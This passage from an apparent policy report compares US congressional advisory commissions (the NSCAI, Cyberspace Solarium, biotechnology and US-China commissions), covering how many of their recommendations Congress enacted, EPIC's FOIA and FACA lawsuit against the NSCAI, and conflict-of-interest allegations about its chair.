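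The commission made some firmer requests. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSCAI Final Report Prioritizes U.S. Global Competition, Conflict Preparation, and Enhanced Protection* (2021), the commission wanted Congress to require assessments of AI's risks and effects, and proposed outside centers to test systems.

John Davisson, a lawyer at the privacy group EPIC, thought the commission had avoided the main issue. He told Nextgov for *Lawmakers, Experts, Industry Highlight Need for Ethics After Defense Commission Releases Final* (2021) that it could have recommended legal limits on the government's use of AI but had asked for another study instead. Several commissioners defended the proposal in *Caution ahead*, an opinion piece for The Hill written with members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the watchdog that grew out of the 9/11 Commission's work. They called for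 a task force with a fixed end date. If Davisson was right, the proposal's failure mattered little, because Congress could have written limits without waiting for the task force.

The commission had asked either the president or Congress to establish the task force, which may have made it easier for each to leave the job to the other. The agencies that use these systems also had little reason to push for more supervision. In an article that Brewminate republished, civil-liberties lawyers from the Brennan Center and the ACLU expected the FBI, CIA and NSA to resent an oversight body that questioned their programs.

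The White House budget office has issued rules for AI that affects people's rights, so the executive branch has dealt with part of the subject without a statute. GAO compared the office's guidance with ten challenges that AI poses for privacy and recommended that it fill the remaining gaps. A larger gap is the deliberate exclusion of national security systems from the rules, which the lawyers' article pointed out. Those systems were the commission's main concern. In testimony for a June 2026 hearing, Guariglia (2026) objected that government secrecy still hides such systems' training data and decision-making from independent auditors and the people the systems affect.

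## The Cyberspace Solarium Commission compared with the NSCAI

Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission and the NSCAI in the same 2018 law, and both got their first large batch of proposals into the fiscal 2021 NDAA, which enacted 22 recommendations from Solarium and 19 from the NSCAI. The difference in what came later is better documented. Solarium's successor has graded every recommendation in yearly reports, and the scores rose for three years before falling sharply in 2025.

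### A strategy exercise with legislators in it

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission took its name from a 1953 exercise in which President Dwight Eisenhower had rival teams argue for different strategies against the Soviet Union. The exercise led to a presidential directive on nuclear-backed deterrence, according to FDD. Senator Ben Sasse, who drafted the provision creating the commission, complained in a statement carried by the radio station KNLV that Washington had operated for decades without a cyber strategy.

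Congress asked the commission to consider three approaches: deterring attackers, promoting international norms, and "persistent engagement," which means confronting adversaries in cyberspace continually instead of waiting for a major attack. Staff task forces developed competing strategies and tested them against hypothetical attacks in front of the commissioners and other experts. The commission combined the approaches into a strategy it called layered cyber deterrence, in which the United States would shape other countries' behavior, make attacks less rewarding, and penalize attackers.

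The statute reserved seats for sitting legislators. The Senate majority leader, for example, chose one senator and two outsiders, according to C4ISRNET's *The US cyberspace commission is taking shape slowly* (2018). Sasse and Representative Jim Langevin joined the co-chairs, Senator Angus King and Representative Mike Gallagher. Four more seats went to senior officials: the FBI director, the deputy director of national intelligence, and the deputy secretaries of defense and homeland security. The other six members came from outside government. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cyberspace Solarium Commission* (2020) notes that Congress authorized $4 million for the work. That was less than half of what the NSCAI received for its first year.

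Having officials as members was unusual. Suzanne Spaulding, one of the outside commissioners, told FDD that most commissions work in secret and then surprise the executive branch with a finished report, which the executive branch takes months to review. An adviser to the commission said the officials cooperated because, if they stayed away, Congress "might make laws that they didn't like."

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission (2020) published its report on March 11, 2020. The report opened with a short story, narrated by a Senate aide looking out over a ruined Washington, and made 82 recommendations. The staff had turned 54 of them into more than 250 pages of draft legislation. Later papers on topics including the pandemic, the federal workforce and disinformation brought the total to 116 recommendations.

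### The first defense bill

In January 2021 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission (2021) announced that 27 provisions of the fiscal 2021 NDAA came from 25 of its recommendations. Unlike the NSCAI's figure of 19, this count came with a list matching each section of the law to a recommendation. The National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, compiled a similar table, *Cyberspace Solarium Recommendations in FY21 National Defense Authorization Act* (2020).

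The commission's total is slightly generous. One of the 27 provisions extended the commission's own life, which the commission listed as "recommendation 0.0." The rest correspond to 22 numbered recommendations in the March 2020 report, a figure FDD also used later. Those 22 are 27 percent of the 82 recommendations, or 41 percent of the 54 that had draft text.

Many of the provisions were modest. By the commission's descriptions, 11 of the 27 required only a report, review or assessment, and four more required a plan or strategy. The section headed "Establishment of an Integrated Cybersecurity Center" only ordered a report on the government's existing centers and whether an integrated one could coordinate them better. Congress had treated the NSCAI's AI research resource in much the same way.

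The act also contained about 50 other cyber provisions that committees, members and their staff had developed, so Congress would clearly have legislated on cybersecurity that year even without the commission.

### The National Cyber Director

The most important of the 27 provisions created a National Cyber Director. The commission wanted one Senate-confirmed official in the White House to oversee cybersecurity across the government, and it modeled the position on the U.S. Trade Representative. The White House had a cybersecurity coordinator until the Trump administration abolished the post in 2018, but that job had not required Senate confirmation.

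Langevin put the proposal into a bill, the National Cyber Director Act. Langevin, Gallagher and Spaulding (2020) testified on it before the House Oversight Committee on July 15, 2020, in *U.S. Cybersecurity Preparedness and H.R. 7331, the National Cyber Director Act*. All three appeared as commissioners, and two of them could vote on the bill. King and Gallagher later credited Senator Mike Rounds, who was not on the commission, with getting the post into the final NDAA. President Trump vetoed the NDAA over other matters, but Congress overrode him on January 1, 2021, and Section 1752, which created the post, became law.

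The commission almost certainly affected the timing and design of the post. It is harder to say how much Langevin would have achieved as an ordinary member of Congress, since he had followed cybersecurity for years and could have introduced a bill anyway.

Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of the National Security Agency and one of the Solarium commissioners, became the first national cyber director in 2021. His office led work on the national cybersecurity strategy of March 2023. By 2024 it had completed 33 of the strategy's 36 initial projects, according to CSC 2.0's *Annual Assessments*, and Congress had given it $22 million for fiscal 2024. The Senate confirmed a third director, Sean Cairncross, in August 2025, by which time the office had 85 staff.

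The government carried out this recommendation, but the director has less power than the title suggests. Ma (2025) found in the *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* that the office can review agencies' cyber budgets but can't make agencies change them, and has no mandate to reconcile conflicting cyber regulations. The second director, Harry Coker, said as he left that the office still depended more on informal influence than on legal authority. Ma wants the president to strengthen the office by executive order.

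### Who grades the recommendations, and how

The fiscal 2021 NDAA required the commission to report annually on how far the government had carried out its recommendations. The commission issued the first report in August 2021. After the commission closed, CSC 2.0 took over the reports. CSC 2.0 is a project at FDD led by Mark Montgomery, the commission's former executive director. Jiwon Ma wrote the 2025 edition. The assessors therefore have close ties to the commission, but they explain their reasoning on each recommendation, which lets readers check it.

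The grades for the original 82 recommendations, in percent, were:

| Grade | Meaning | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implemented | Law passed, executive order issued or other definitive action taken | 22.0 | 30.5 | 40.2 | 47.6 | 35.4 |
| Nearing implementation | Partly in law or policy, or has a clear path to approval | 13.4 | 28.0 | 28.0 | 31.7 | 34.1 |
| On track | Under consideration, or showing measurable progress | 43.9 | 26.8 | 22.0 | 12.2 | 17.1 |
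| Progress limited | Not rejected, but no known action under way | 15.9 | 12.2 | 8.5 | 7.3 | 11.0 |
| Significant barriers | Not expected to move unless a crisis revives it | 4.9 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

A recommendation can earn the top grade as soon as a law passes, whether or not the law has been carried out. Recommendation 6.2.4, for instance, was to "assess and address" the threat that quantum computers pose to national security systems. Ma counts it as implemented because Congress ordered an assessment. She was stricter about a proposal to require searches for intruders on defense contractors' networks, giving it only partial credit after Congress ordered a feasibility study.

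FDD's 58 percent success rate for 2022 combines the top two grades, which makes the commission look more successful than it was. CSC 2.0's *2022 Annual Report on Implementation* (2022) put 25 recommendations in the top grade and 23 in the second, and the second grade can include measures still waiting for approval. The share fully implemented was 30.5 percent, almost the same as Tama's 31 percent for commissions not prompted by a crisis.

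On that comparison, Solarium's early record was ordinary. The comparison is rough because CSC 2.0 grades every recommendation, not just the main ones, but it does not support FDD's description of the commission as an exceptional success. The commission scored better in its third and fourth years, after Tama's two-year limit.

FDD also wrote on October 9, 2025, that "three-quarters of CSC recommendations have been implemented." Less than two weeks later, Ma reported that 35 percent had been implemented, or 70 percent counting those nearing implementation. She also wrote that more than three-quarters of all 116 recommendations were implemented or nearly so, but the counts in her chart add up to 79, or 68 percent.

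A high score would not show that the country was safer. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's *Solarium Chairs Announce Progress Report of Commission Agenda for 2021* (2021) distinguished carrying out a recommendation from its effect on security, and acknowledged that judging the overall strategy would take more time and clearer measures.

### The 2025 decline

The number of fully implemented Solarium recommendations fell from 39 to 29 between 2024 and 2025, the first large reversal. Nextgov's *US cyber policy goals have regressed during Trump 2.0 in ‘unprecedented setback’* (2025) blamed cuts at several agencies and the politicization of work on disinformation.

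Most of the reversals Ma describes came from the executive branch. The administration proposed cutting about a third of the workforce at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main civilian cyber defense agency. It also abolished a council that had given companies legal protection when they shared information with the government, and some companies then shared less. In August 2025 the director of national intelligence announced the closure of a cyber threat center that the commission had wanted to strengthen.

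The State Department's cyber bureau is an example of what the lower scores mean. The department created it in April 2022, and Congress wrote it into law that December. Its first ambassador left in January 2025, the administration nominated no successor, and the department lost money and staff for cyber diplomacy. Ma lowered the grade from full to partial implementation even though the law was still in force. Passing the law should have been enough for the top grade under the published definition.

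Her decision is sensible, because a bureau without a leader or adequate staff can't do what the commission intended. But part of the decline therefore reflects how well offices were working, and earlier scores may have credited laws before anyone knew how well they would work. The grades are also a tool for advocacy. Ma's report opens with five requests to Congress and the administration, and a falling score strengthens the case for them. However, a group interested only in promoting the commission's legacy would be unlikely to announce that a quarter of its successes were gone.

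The 2025 scores are still the latest. FDD's *Cyberspace Solarium Commission*, which lists the project's publications through November 24, 2026, includes no 2026 edition. The dispute over CISA has continued. In June 2026, Ma wrote that Congress was considering cuts to the agency, according to FDD's *Salt Typhoon* page.

### The two commissions side by side

| | Solarium Commission | NSCAI |
|---|---|---|
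| Sitting members of Congress | 4 of 14, including both co-chairs | None of 15 |
| Seats for serving agency leaders | 4 | None |
| Breadth of mandate | A strategy against major cyberattacks | Nine subjects, from research funding to ethics |
| Draft bill text | For 54 of 82 recommendations | For many recommendations, from March 2020 on |
| Follow-up body | CSC 2.0, which grades every recommendation | SCSP, which promotes unfinished proposals and new ones |
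| Transparency | Public report and grades; a 2018 version of its founding bill had a FOIA exemption | Public reports; FOIA requests brought out internal records |
| Enacted in the fiscal 2021 NDAA | 22 recommendations: 27 percent of all, 41 percent of those with draft text | 19 recommendations: 16 to 42 percent, depending on the total used |
| Implemented | 48 percent in 2024, 35 percent in 2025 | No comparable score |

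The transparency row's information about the FOIA exemption comes from Unredacted's *NDAA Includes More Unnecessary B3 Exemptions*, which criticized the bill before it became law. Neither commission's openness is obviously connected to how many of its proposals Congress enacted.

### Which differences could explain the results

Solarium's staff thought its sitting legislators mattered most. One senior director told FDD that having subcommittee chairmen on the commission "was really the thing that was the big difference." Langevin chaired the House Armed Services subcommittee that handled cyber policy, and King sat on the Senate Armed Services Committee. The commission's legislators also signed a joint letter, as members of Congress, asking appropriators to fund its proposals.

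But Langevin also helped the NSCAI, in the same committee and on the same bill. For proposals about the Pentagon, a supportive subcommittee chairman seems to have been nearly as useful as one who sat on the commission. This would explain why the two commissions' totals for the fiscal 2021 NDAA are so close.

Having sitting members of Congress as commissioners may have helped more with proposals outside the armed services committees' usual jurisdiction. The proposals for a National Cyber Director and for the NSCAI's Technology Competitiveness Council both called for a new senior adviser in the White House, and both had draft text and bipartisan support. The director proposal also had a House bill, a hearing before the responsible committee and commissioners in Congress who could pursue it through the final negotiations. The council proposal got only a floor amendment, which was not adopted.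 Sasse, a Solarium commissioner, co-sponsored that amendment, so the support of one Solarium legislator was not enough. The council also threatened the influence of more of the president's existing advisers than the director did.

The kind of advice each commission gave probably mattered as much as who gave it. Solarium often proposed strengthening or writing into law something that already existed, such as CISA or the FBI's cyber task force. The NSCAI proposed a university, a new science agency and $32 billion a year for research. When Solarium asked for new institutions, it usually failed too, with the main exception of the Office of the National Cyber Director. Congress has not created the cybersecurity committees Solarium proposed for each chamber, revived the Office of Technology Assessment or set up a bureau of cyber statistics.

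Events also favored Solarium. Neither commission began with a crisis, but in December 2020 investigators discovered that Russian hackers had entered federal agencies through software made by SolarWinds, and in May 2021 a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline, a major fuel supplier to the East Coast. Both incidents came too late to affect the text of the fiscal 2021 NDAA, but they could well have helped Solarium's scores over the next three years, when AI had no comparable emergency.

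Some popular explanations for Solarium's success apply equally to the NSCAI. Both commissions drafted bill text for the NDAA and published recommendations in March 2020. Montgomery thought the pandemic had helped Solarium by disrupting lobbying just when staff were looking for material to put in the bill. If he was right, the pandemic should have helped the NSCAI in the same way.

The commissions' shared origin makes it reasonable to rule out the year, the president and the choice of bill as causes of any difference between them. But they also differed in membership, subject, ambition and the events that followed, and two cases are too few to separate the effects of these factors. It is also uncertain whether Solarium did better overall, because nobody has graded the NSCAI's recommendations on the same scale. Someone could grade its 45 main recommendations from public records, which would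 be more useful than another round of interviews with former staff.

### The biotechnology commission

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress created in the fiscal 2022 NDAA, has features of both earlier bodies. Like Solarium, it has sitting members from both chambers and a senator, Todd Young, as its chair. Recent bills for an AI commission have also copied the use of sitting members. Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the NSCAI, was also an NSCEB commissioner. Biotechnology is as broad a subject as AI, with uses in medicine, farming and industry as well as defense.

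The NSCEB copied the NSCAI's practice of sending Congress proposals before the final report. It published a set of proposals in May 2024, and its *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Announces FY25 NDAA Biotechnology Provisions* (2024) credited them with new Pentagon authorities and requirements enacted that December. The final report followed in April 2025 with 49 recommendations, according to GIANT FM's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology urges swift action*. The commission asked for at least $15 billion over five years. By law it would stay open for 18 months after reporting, according to its entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, so it had time to work on two more defense bills.

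President Trump signed the first of these, the fiscal 2026 NDAA, in December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Biotech Eyed as Key National Security Capability in Defense Law* (2026) described biotechnology as a significant part of it. It is unclear how many of the 49 recommendations the law contains. Representative Ro Khanna, a commissioner, said in a statement posted by Capitol Releases that an NDAA written after the report included "many recommendations" from it, which is no more precise than the early claims made for the NSCAI. The NSCEB's publicity lists its successes by section of the bill. Dividing the number of sections by 49 would give a misleading adoption rate, because one recommendation can produce several sections, as when a single Solarium recommendation on CISA led to four sections of the fiscal 2021 act.

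The act's best-known biotechnology measure, the BIOSECURE Act, is also poor evidence of the commission's influence. Legislators had introduced it by early 2024, more than a year before the commission's final report, and one of the bill's first House sponsors was Mike Gallagher, Solarium's co-chair. It restricts federal agencies and recipients of federal money from using certain foreign biotechnology suppliers. The House passed a compromise NDAA containing it by 312 votes to 112, according to McGuireWoods Consulting's *BIOSECURE Act Included in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025).

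A smaller measure, Representative Chrissy Houlahan's House amendment on biotechnology training, has a clearer link. Her office told DefenseScoop that the amendment was "a reflection of the findings" of the commission. Houlahan had also sponsored the provision that required the Pentagon to respond to the NSCAI's recommendations.

The National Biotechnology Initiative Act, which members introduced in both chambers after the report came out, is a better test of the model. The Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* explains that the act would have the president coordinate biotechnology work across the government. Like the NSCAI's civilian proposals, it needs support well beyond the armed services committees. If the commissioners who serve in Congress can get it enacted, that would be better evidence for putting legislators on commissions than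 another list of Pentagon provisions.

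## The lawsuit over the NSCAI's secrecy, and the dispute over its members' interests

The NSCAI held its first five full meetings in private, between March 2019 and January 2020. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group in Washington, sued for access, and a federal judge ruled in its favor twice. The commission then had to release emails and papers that show in unusual detail how such a body works. They also added to a dispute over whether its members stood to profit from their own advice.

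### The requests and the suit

EPIC sent its first request for the commission's records to the Defense Department in February 2019. The department replied that it could not meet FOIA's 20-day limit, and it refused to expedite the request because EPIC had not shown that the information would lose its value. The department was probably the wrong place to ask, because the commission was a separate body, though it was funded from the department's budget.

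On September 11, EPIC wrote to the commission itself, asking for its records and for admission to its upcoming meetings. On September 27, EPIC sued the commission, the Defense Department, Eric Schmidt as chair and Yll Bajraktari as executive director. EPIC's *Complaint for Injunctive, Mandamus, and Declaratory Relief* (2019) alleged that the commission had held at least 13 meetings, as well as its briefings, in private. It also said that EPIC had found no public sign that the commission had considered privacy.

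Judge Trevor McFadden refused to order immediate action because EPIC had not shown that waiting would cause it irreparable harm. But the hearing established that the commission probably had the records EPIC wanted and had no system for answering FOIA requests. Government lawyers said the commission did not need one because FOIA did not apply to it, and McFadden took up that question first.

### Why FOIA applied

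FOIA covers only agencies, which it defines to include any "establishment in the executive branch." McFadden (2019) ruled on December 3, in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, that the NSCAI was an agency. The 2018 defense act had created the commission "in the executive branch" and called it an independent establishment, which another statute defines as an establishment in the executive branch. "Congress could have hardly been clearer," McFadden wrote. An appeals court had reached the same result in 1990 for a nuclear safety board whose statute had almost identical wording.

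Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission in the same act as the NSCAI, but did not place it in the executive branch and explicitly exempted it from FOIA. This also helped EPIC's case, because it showed that Congress knew how to exempt a commission and had not exempted the NSCAI.

The government wanted the judge to look at what the commission did rather than what the statute called it. Courts had excused some White House offices from FOIA, reasoning that exposing the president's closest advisers would interfere with the presidency. The government argued that the commission raised a similar separation-of-powers concern because members of Congress had chosen most of the commissioners.

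McFadden answered that judges can use such concerns to choose between two possible readings of a law, but that this law had only one. The commission was also not in the White House, and the government had stressed that the president had no control over it, which made it hard to explain how releasing its records would disrupt the president's work.

### Why FACA applied too

The commission began handing over records in late January 2020. The government's lawyers then used the first ruling to argue that if the commission was an agency, it could not also be an advisory committee, so FACA's rules on open meetings did not apply to it.

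McFadden rejected this on June 1, 2020, in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. FACA covers a commission that a statute sets up to advise the president or an agency, unless all its members are full-time or permanent part-time federal employees. The NSCAI had to send its recommendations to the president as well as to Congress. Congress had exempted Solarium from FACA but not the NSCAI. When it extended the NSCAI's life in the fiscal 2020 NDAA, it exempted a different advisory board and again left the NSCAI covered.

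The judge answered the agency argument by distinguishing two definitions of "agency" in federal law. The older one comes from the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions and how people can challenge them. Courts have read it to cover only bodies with substantial independent authority, such as the power to issue binding orders. Congress adopted a wider definition in 1974, for FOIA alone. The government cited cases in which judges had said that an advisory committee cannot be an agency, but those cases all concerned the older definition. The NSCAI could only study and recommend, and had no subpoena power. It was an agency only under FOIA's wider definition, so it could also be an advisory committee.

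EPIC lost three of its claims because of this reasoning. They relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which allows suits only against agencies in the narrower sense. EPIC still got what it wanted through a writ of mandamus, a court order that makes an official carry out a legal duty.

The government had two other objections:

- **The laws conflict.** FOIA lets an agency withhold its internal deliberations, while FACA is supposed to open an advisory committee's work to the public. McFadden pointed out that FACA's own section on records already incorporates FOIA's exemptions. He compared the commission to Janus, the Roman god with two faces. FOIA made it look back and produce old records on request, and FACA made it look ahead and announce its meetings. Complying with both might be a burden, but prosecutors already cope with at least three overlapping sets of disclosure rules.
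- **The commissioners were permanent part-time employees.** McFadden found that they were neither permanent nor part-time. They held their posts for the life of a temporary body, and they had other jobs and met as a full group only every other month. He cited a 1993 appeals ruling on President Bill Clinton's health care task force. The judges in that case had worried that an agency could escape FACA by putting ten private citizens on its payroll for two days.

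EPIC won largely because of a few words in one statute. Congress can exempt the next commission with a single sentence, and a 2026 bill for a new AI commission would exempt it from both the Freedom of Information Act and the Federal Advisory Committee Act.

### What changed in practice

The commission now had to announce its meetings, open them and make its papers available. In *Increasing Transparency at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, Levine (2020) expected a noticeable difference because the commission still had more than a year to run. She was right about the final report, which commissioners approved on March 1, 2021, after a series of public meetings. Outsiders, including EPIC, sent comments on the draft. EPIC's list of the commission's records shows that it also released them in 14 batches through February 2021.

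But the order on meetings came too late to give the public access to some of the commission's most influential work, including its proposal for a steering committee on emerging technology. The commission had prepared and published its first recommendations before the public had any right to attend its meetings, and the House Armed Services Committee took up several of those recommendations a month after the ruling.

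The two sides settled in July 2021. On July 6 they asked the court to dismiss the case, and it did so the next day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021). EPIC (2021) explained that the settlement dealt with its claim for attorney's fees. By then EPIC had thousands of pages of records, and the commission had less than three months left.

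### The commission at work

Schmidt's emails from the commission's first months are among the most informative records. On April 22, 2019, six weeks after the first meeting, Bajraktari emailed Schmidt and Robert Work, the vice chair, for permission to seek a later closing date, according to records that EPIC (2020) obtained. He warned that the armed services committees were already drafting the next NDAA. Schmidt agreed ten minutes later and Work within the hour. Bajraktari's message also covered how to explain the extension to the other commissioners, which suggests that the leaders decided before consulting them.

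The staff were also building support in the Senate, without the public's knowledge, long before they had anything to recommend. In late April Bajraktari met someone he described as an old friend, an aide to Mitch McConnell, then the majority leader. The aide offered to bring 70 to 100 policy staffers to a briefing on AI, which Bajraktari told Schmidt and Work would help the commission win supporters. Former Solarium staff recommend this kind of early contact, and it probably helps explain why the NSCAI's drafts later got sponsors so quickly.

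Ideas also came to the commission from Congress. On April 17, 2019, Senator Chuck Schumer sent Schmidt a draft bill and asked for his thoughts, signing off as "Your friend, Chuck." The bill would have renamed the National Science Foundation, given it a technology directorate and authorized $100 billion over five years. In May, Schmidt asked the commission's staff to write a response he could send, and Bajraktari offered to have one ready by the next day.

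This exchange is evidence about who deserves credit for the technology directorate that Congress created in 2022. Schumer had a detailed plan for such a directorate a year before he introduced the Endless Frontier Act, and almost two years before the commission proposed its own technology foundation. He did not get the idea from the commission's report, though the commission may have helped him refine the plan.

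Schmidt also commented on the commission's early conclusions. In August 2019 the staff sent a draft "beliefs document" to all the commissioners, outside AI experts and a group they called "Friends of the Commission." Bajraktari called the draft a strong foundation for the November interim report. In emails that EPIC (2021) obtained, Schmidt replied with a recommendation to tell readers that people would have to supervise AI systems because of their flaws. He defended admitting foreign students, arguing that the benefits far outweighed the risk of leaks. He also wanted a national disaster plan in case the country lost its overseas chip supply, and some mention of hardware accelerators, the specialized chips that run AI.

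Schmidt's comments show how hard it is to infer a motive from an email. Almost any expert would have told the commission that AI chips mattered, but a critic could see self-interest in his request to mention them because Google, which he used to run, designs its own.

Outside organizations also supplied some of the commission's material. EPIC highlighted a presentation on preparing a workforce for AI that endorsed software for screening job applicants and suggested using wearable devices that track employees' conversations. It also highlighted a report in the commission's files on Chinese surveillance that called the consequences "draconian" but described mass surveillance as "a killer application" for AI. Receiving a presentation is weak evidence that the commission accepted its advice, and the final report, for example, did not propose that employees wear tracking devices.

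The government also blacked out much of what would reveal outside influence. It removed the names of the experts and "friends" who saw the beliefs document, and most of what a group of University of Pennsylvania professors had told the staff about research funding. The records show that outsiders had early access to the commission's thinking, but they often don't show who those outsiders were or what they said.

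### Members with something to gain

The commission included executives from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, all of which sell technology to the government. In *Playing Both Sides*, an analysis for EPIC, Winters (2022) argued that such companies stood to profit from the commission's recommendations. This was certainly true of cloud companies, because the commission's proposed research resource would have brought them new business, regardless of how much it saved the government. The head of Amazon's cloud business was a commissioner.

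Most of the criticism concerned Schmidt. In December 2022 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to the defense secretary about his investments, drawing on reporting by CNBC and Protocol, a technology news site. Warren (2022) cited an estimate that he and his business partners had put more than $2 billion into AI companies. His venture capital firm, Innovation Endeavors, had backed Rebellion Defense, which the Air Force had selected for contracts with a ceiling of $950 million. The firm had also backed Duality Technologies, which won contracts from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, while Schmidt chaired the commission. Schmidt had personally invested in Beacon, a freight company that used AI.

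Schmidt's claims about the commission's influence made the conflict look worse. Warren quoted him saying that the commission had helped get one bill "modified by $200 billion." In a September 2021 Twitter post, which Winters reproduced, the commission also boasted that its work had "inspired hundreds of bills," some of them already law. That post may be the source of the mistaken claim that the commission's advice had entered 190 laws.

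A second set of allegations concerned China. *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry*, published in April 2024 by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, reported that a foundation controlled by Schmidt and his wife put nearly $17 million into an investment fund in 2019. The fund sent money to Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese private equity firm with many AI holdings. In 2021, the NSCAI's final report described Hillhouse as a "$60 billion behemoth" when discussing the competition democracies faced.

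The investment by Schmidt's foundation was embarrassing, but it doesn't fit the theory that he shaped the report to enrich himself. The commission recommended restricting China's access to chipmaking equipment, which could have hurt Chinese AI companies and therefore the investment, so his financial interests did not all favor the same policy.

The watchdog's emails about a trip to China are more troubling. In September 2019 an employee of Schmidt's private venture, Schmidt Futures, asked the commission's staff about meetings on AI that Schmidt could have there "in a personal capacity." A research director at the commission replied that they would be happy to help. Schmidt spent five days in China that November, two weeks after the interim report came out, and dined with an investor in Chinese AI companies. Justice Department guidance forbids officials in his position to have subordinates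 do personal work on government time. The emails do not show what help the staff gave, so it is unclear whether Schmidt violated that guidance.

### The replies, and what the evidence leaves open

Warren acknowledged that Schmidt had disclosed the Beacon investment to government officials, although the public learned only later of its connection with his advisory work. His ethics form was 38 pages long, while such forms are usually a dozen pages at most, according to EPIC (2021). The commission withheld the entire form from EPIC. Government ethics officers could therefore compare his interests with the commission's work, but nobody outside the government could verify whether they had.

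The conflict-of-interest rules have a gap for broad policy advice. Members of Pentagon advisory committees must stay out of any "particular matter" that could affect an interest they have disclosed, and can face up to five years in prison for a violation. That rule plainly covers a contract with one company. It less clearly covers advice to spend $32 billion a year on AI research, even though such spending could raise the value of every AI company a member owns. Warren asked whether any members had received waivers, stepped aside from meetings or sold investments. Her letter contained questions and allegations rather than findings from an investigation.

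The usual defense of such appointments is that the government needs people who understand the technology. Schmidt went further in May 2023, in a separate argument that companies should set the limits on AI, when he said "there's no way a non-industry person can understand what's possible" (Fortune, 2023). The commission's membership suggests he was exaggerating, because it included an AI specialist from NASA and a university president. The need for expertise is a good reason to have some industry members, but a weaker reason to choose a chair who is investing in the field.

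Work had said that consensus would keep any one member's financial interest from biasing the result. Consensus does guard against a proposal that would help only Oracle or only Google, but it is much less useful when several members share an interest, as they did in higher federal spending on AI. It could also let any of them block a proposal that would cost the industry money.

Schmidt's organizations have said little about the China allegations. The Special Competitive Studies Project, the commission's private successor, declined to comment to the Tech Transparency Project, and Schmidt Futures did not respond.

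None of the released records described here shows that a private interest changed a recommendation. Proving that would take something like successive drafts in which a member's edit favored a company he owned, or a colleague's account of such pressure. Many of the proposals that would have helped the industry, including more research money and chip subsidies, also had supporters with no financial stake in it. The Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* argues that Schmidt and his allies played a major role in shaping the chip legislation, and that the legislation could benefit his investments. Even if both claims are true, they don't show that he supported the subsidies to benefit his investments.

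### The civil-liberties criticism

EPIC had sued over the commission's secrecy, and it also disagreed with many of the commission's recommendations. The table lists EPIC's main complaints beside the final report's proposals.

| Subject | EPIC's criticism | What the final report proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance and government data | The interim report criticized Europe's main privacy law and sought more government access to data on Americans | Mandatory assessments of AI's risks and effects, an independent auditor for AI systems, and a larger role for the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board |
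| Privacy | The final report offered Congress no binding limits to enact | Better privacy notices and assessments, and a task force to recommend legal restrictions |
| Autonomous weapons | The commission did not endorse a ban | Human authorization, proper testing, and a public commitment that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons |

Winters accused the commission of paying "lip service" to privacy and making no specific recommendations to Congress to protect people. That goes too far, since EPIC itself, on its page about the case, credits the final report with "key safeguards," including the mandatory assessments. The group's narrower complaint, that the report lacks binding limits, is sound. The commission drafted statutes to set up new offices but named no government use of AI that Congress should ban. EPIC had warned in its comments on the draft that without such limits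 the technology would soon outpace any attempt to regulate it.

The commission considered a ban on autonomous weapons and rejected it. EPIC called the decision controversial, but nothing in the emails suggests that a commissioner's investments led to it.

The commission was considering AI ethics before EPIC sued, so the lawsuit does not fully account for the safeguards in the final report. In May 2019 Schmidt sent colleagues links to AI ethics guidelines from Europe, Japan and Australia, and by July, two months before the lawsuit, the commission had set up a project on responsible and ethical use. The commission published the safeguards only after it had opened its meetings, and public comment may well have strengthened them.

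## How the US-China Commission advises Congress on AI

Every November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission sends Congress about 30 recommendations, and AI has featured prominently in the last three sets. Unlike the NSCAI, which closed after reporting, the commission continues from year to year, so it can return to a proposal that Congress ignored. But the commission can address AI only where it relates to China, and Congress has often not acted on its advice.

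### A year at the commission

Congress created the commission in October 2000, around the time it was considering permanent normal trade relations with China, the tariff terms that most countries get. Michael Kuiken, now the vice chair, said in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* that legislators approved the trade measures but wanted a body to watch China and the executive branch.

The four party leaders in Congress each choose three of the 12 members, so each party has six seats whoever controls the House or Senate. Members serve two-year terms, and the leaders can reappoint them. None is a sitting legislator, so the commission, like the NSCAI, must find a legislator to introduce its proposals. Some members know Congress well, though, including Kuiken, who spent years on the Senate staff. The current chair, Randall Schriver, is a former Pentagon official whom Senate majority leader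 John Thune reappointed, according to the commission's *Commission Members*.

The commission usually holds six public hearings a year, each with a Republican and a Democratic co-chair. Its staff publish papers between hearings, and the members agree on a report in the fall. For USCC's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025), the commission heard 50 witnesses, and all 12 members voted to approve the text. The report lists ten "key" recommendations separately from the rest.

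Most of this work is public, partly because Congress applied the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) to the commission in 2005. One exception is the second key recommendation of 2025, on technology competition with China, which appears only in a classified annex.

The commission's proposal for a national data initiative took most of 2026 to develop. On April 30, Commissioners Leland Miller and Chris Slevin chaired the year's fifth hearing, on China's strategy for "data dominance." The witnesses included a former FBI agent (hearing transcript, USCC, *Taking a Bigger Byte*, 2026). In August the commission published an issue brief, *The People's Republic of Data* (USCC, *Research* page). The brief argued that American AI companies had used up most of the open internet as training material, while China was collecting business and physical-world data that nobody can copy from websites. Factory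 data, for example, could help China build better software for robots.

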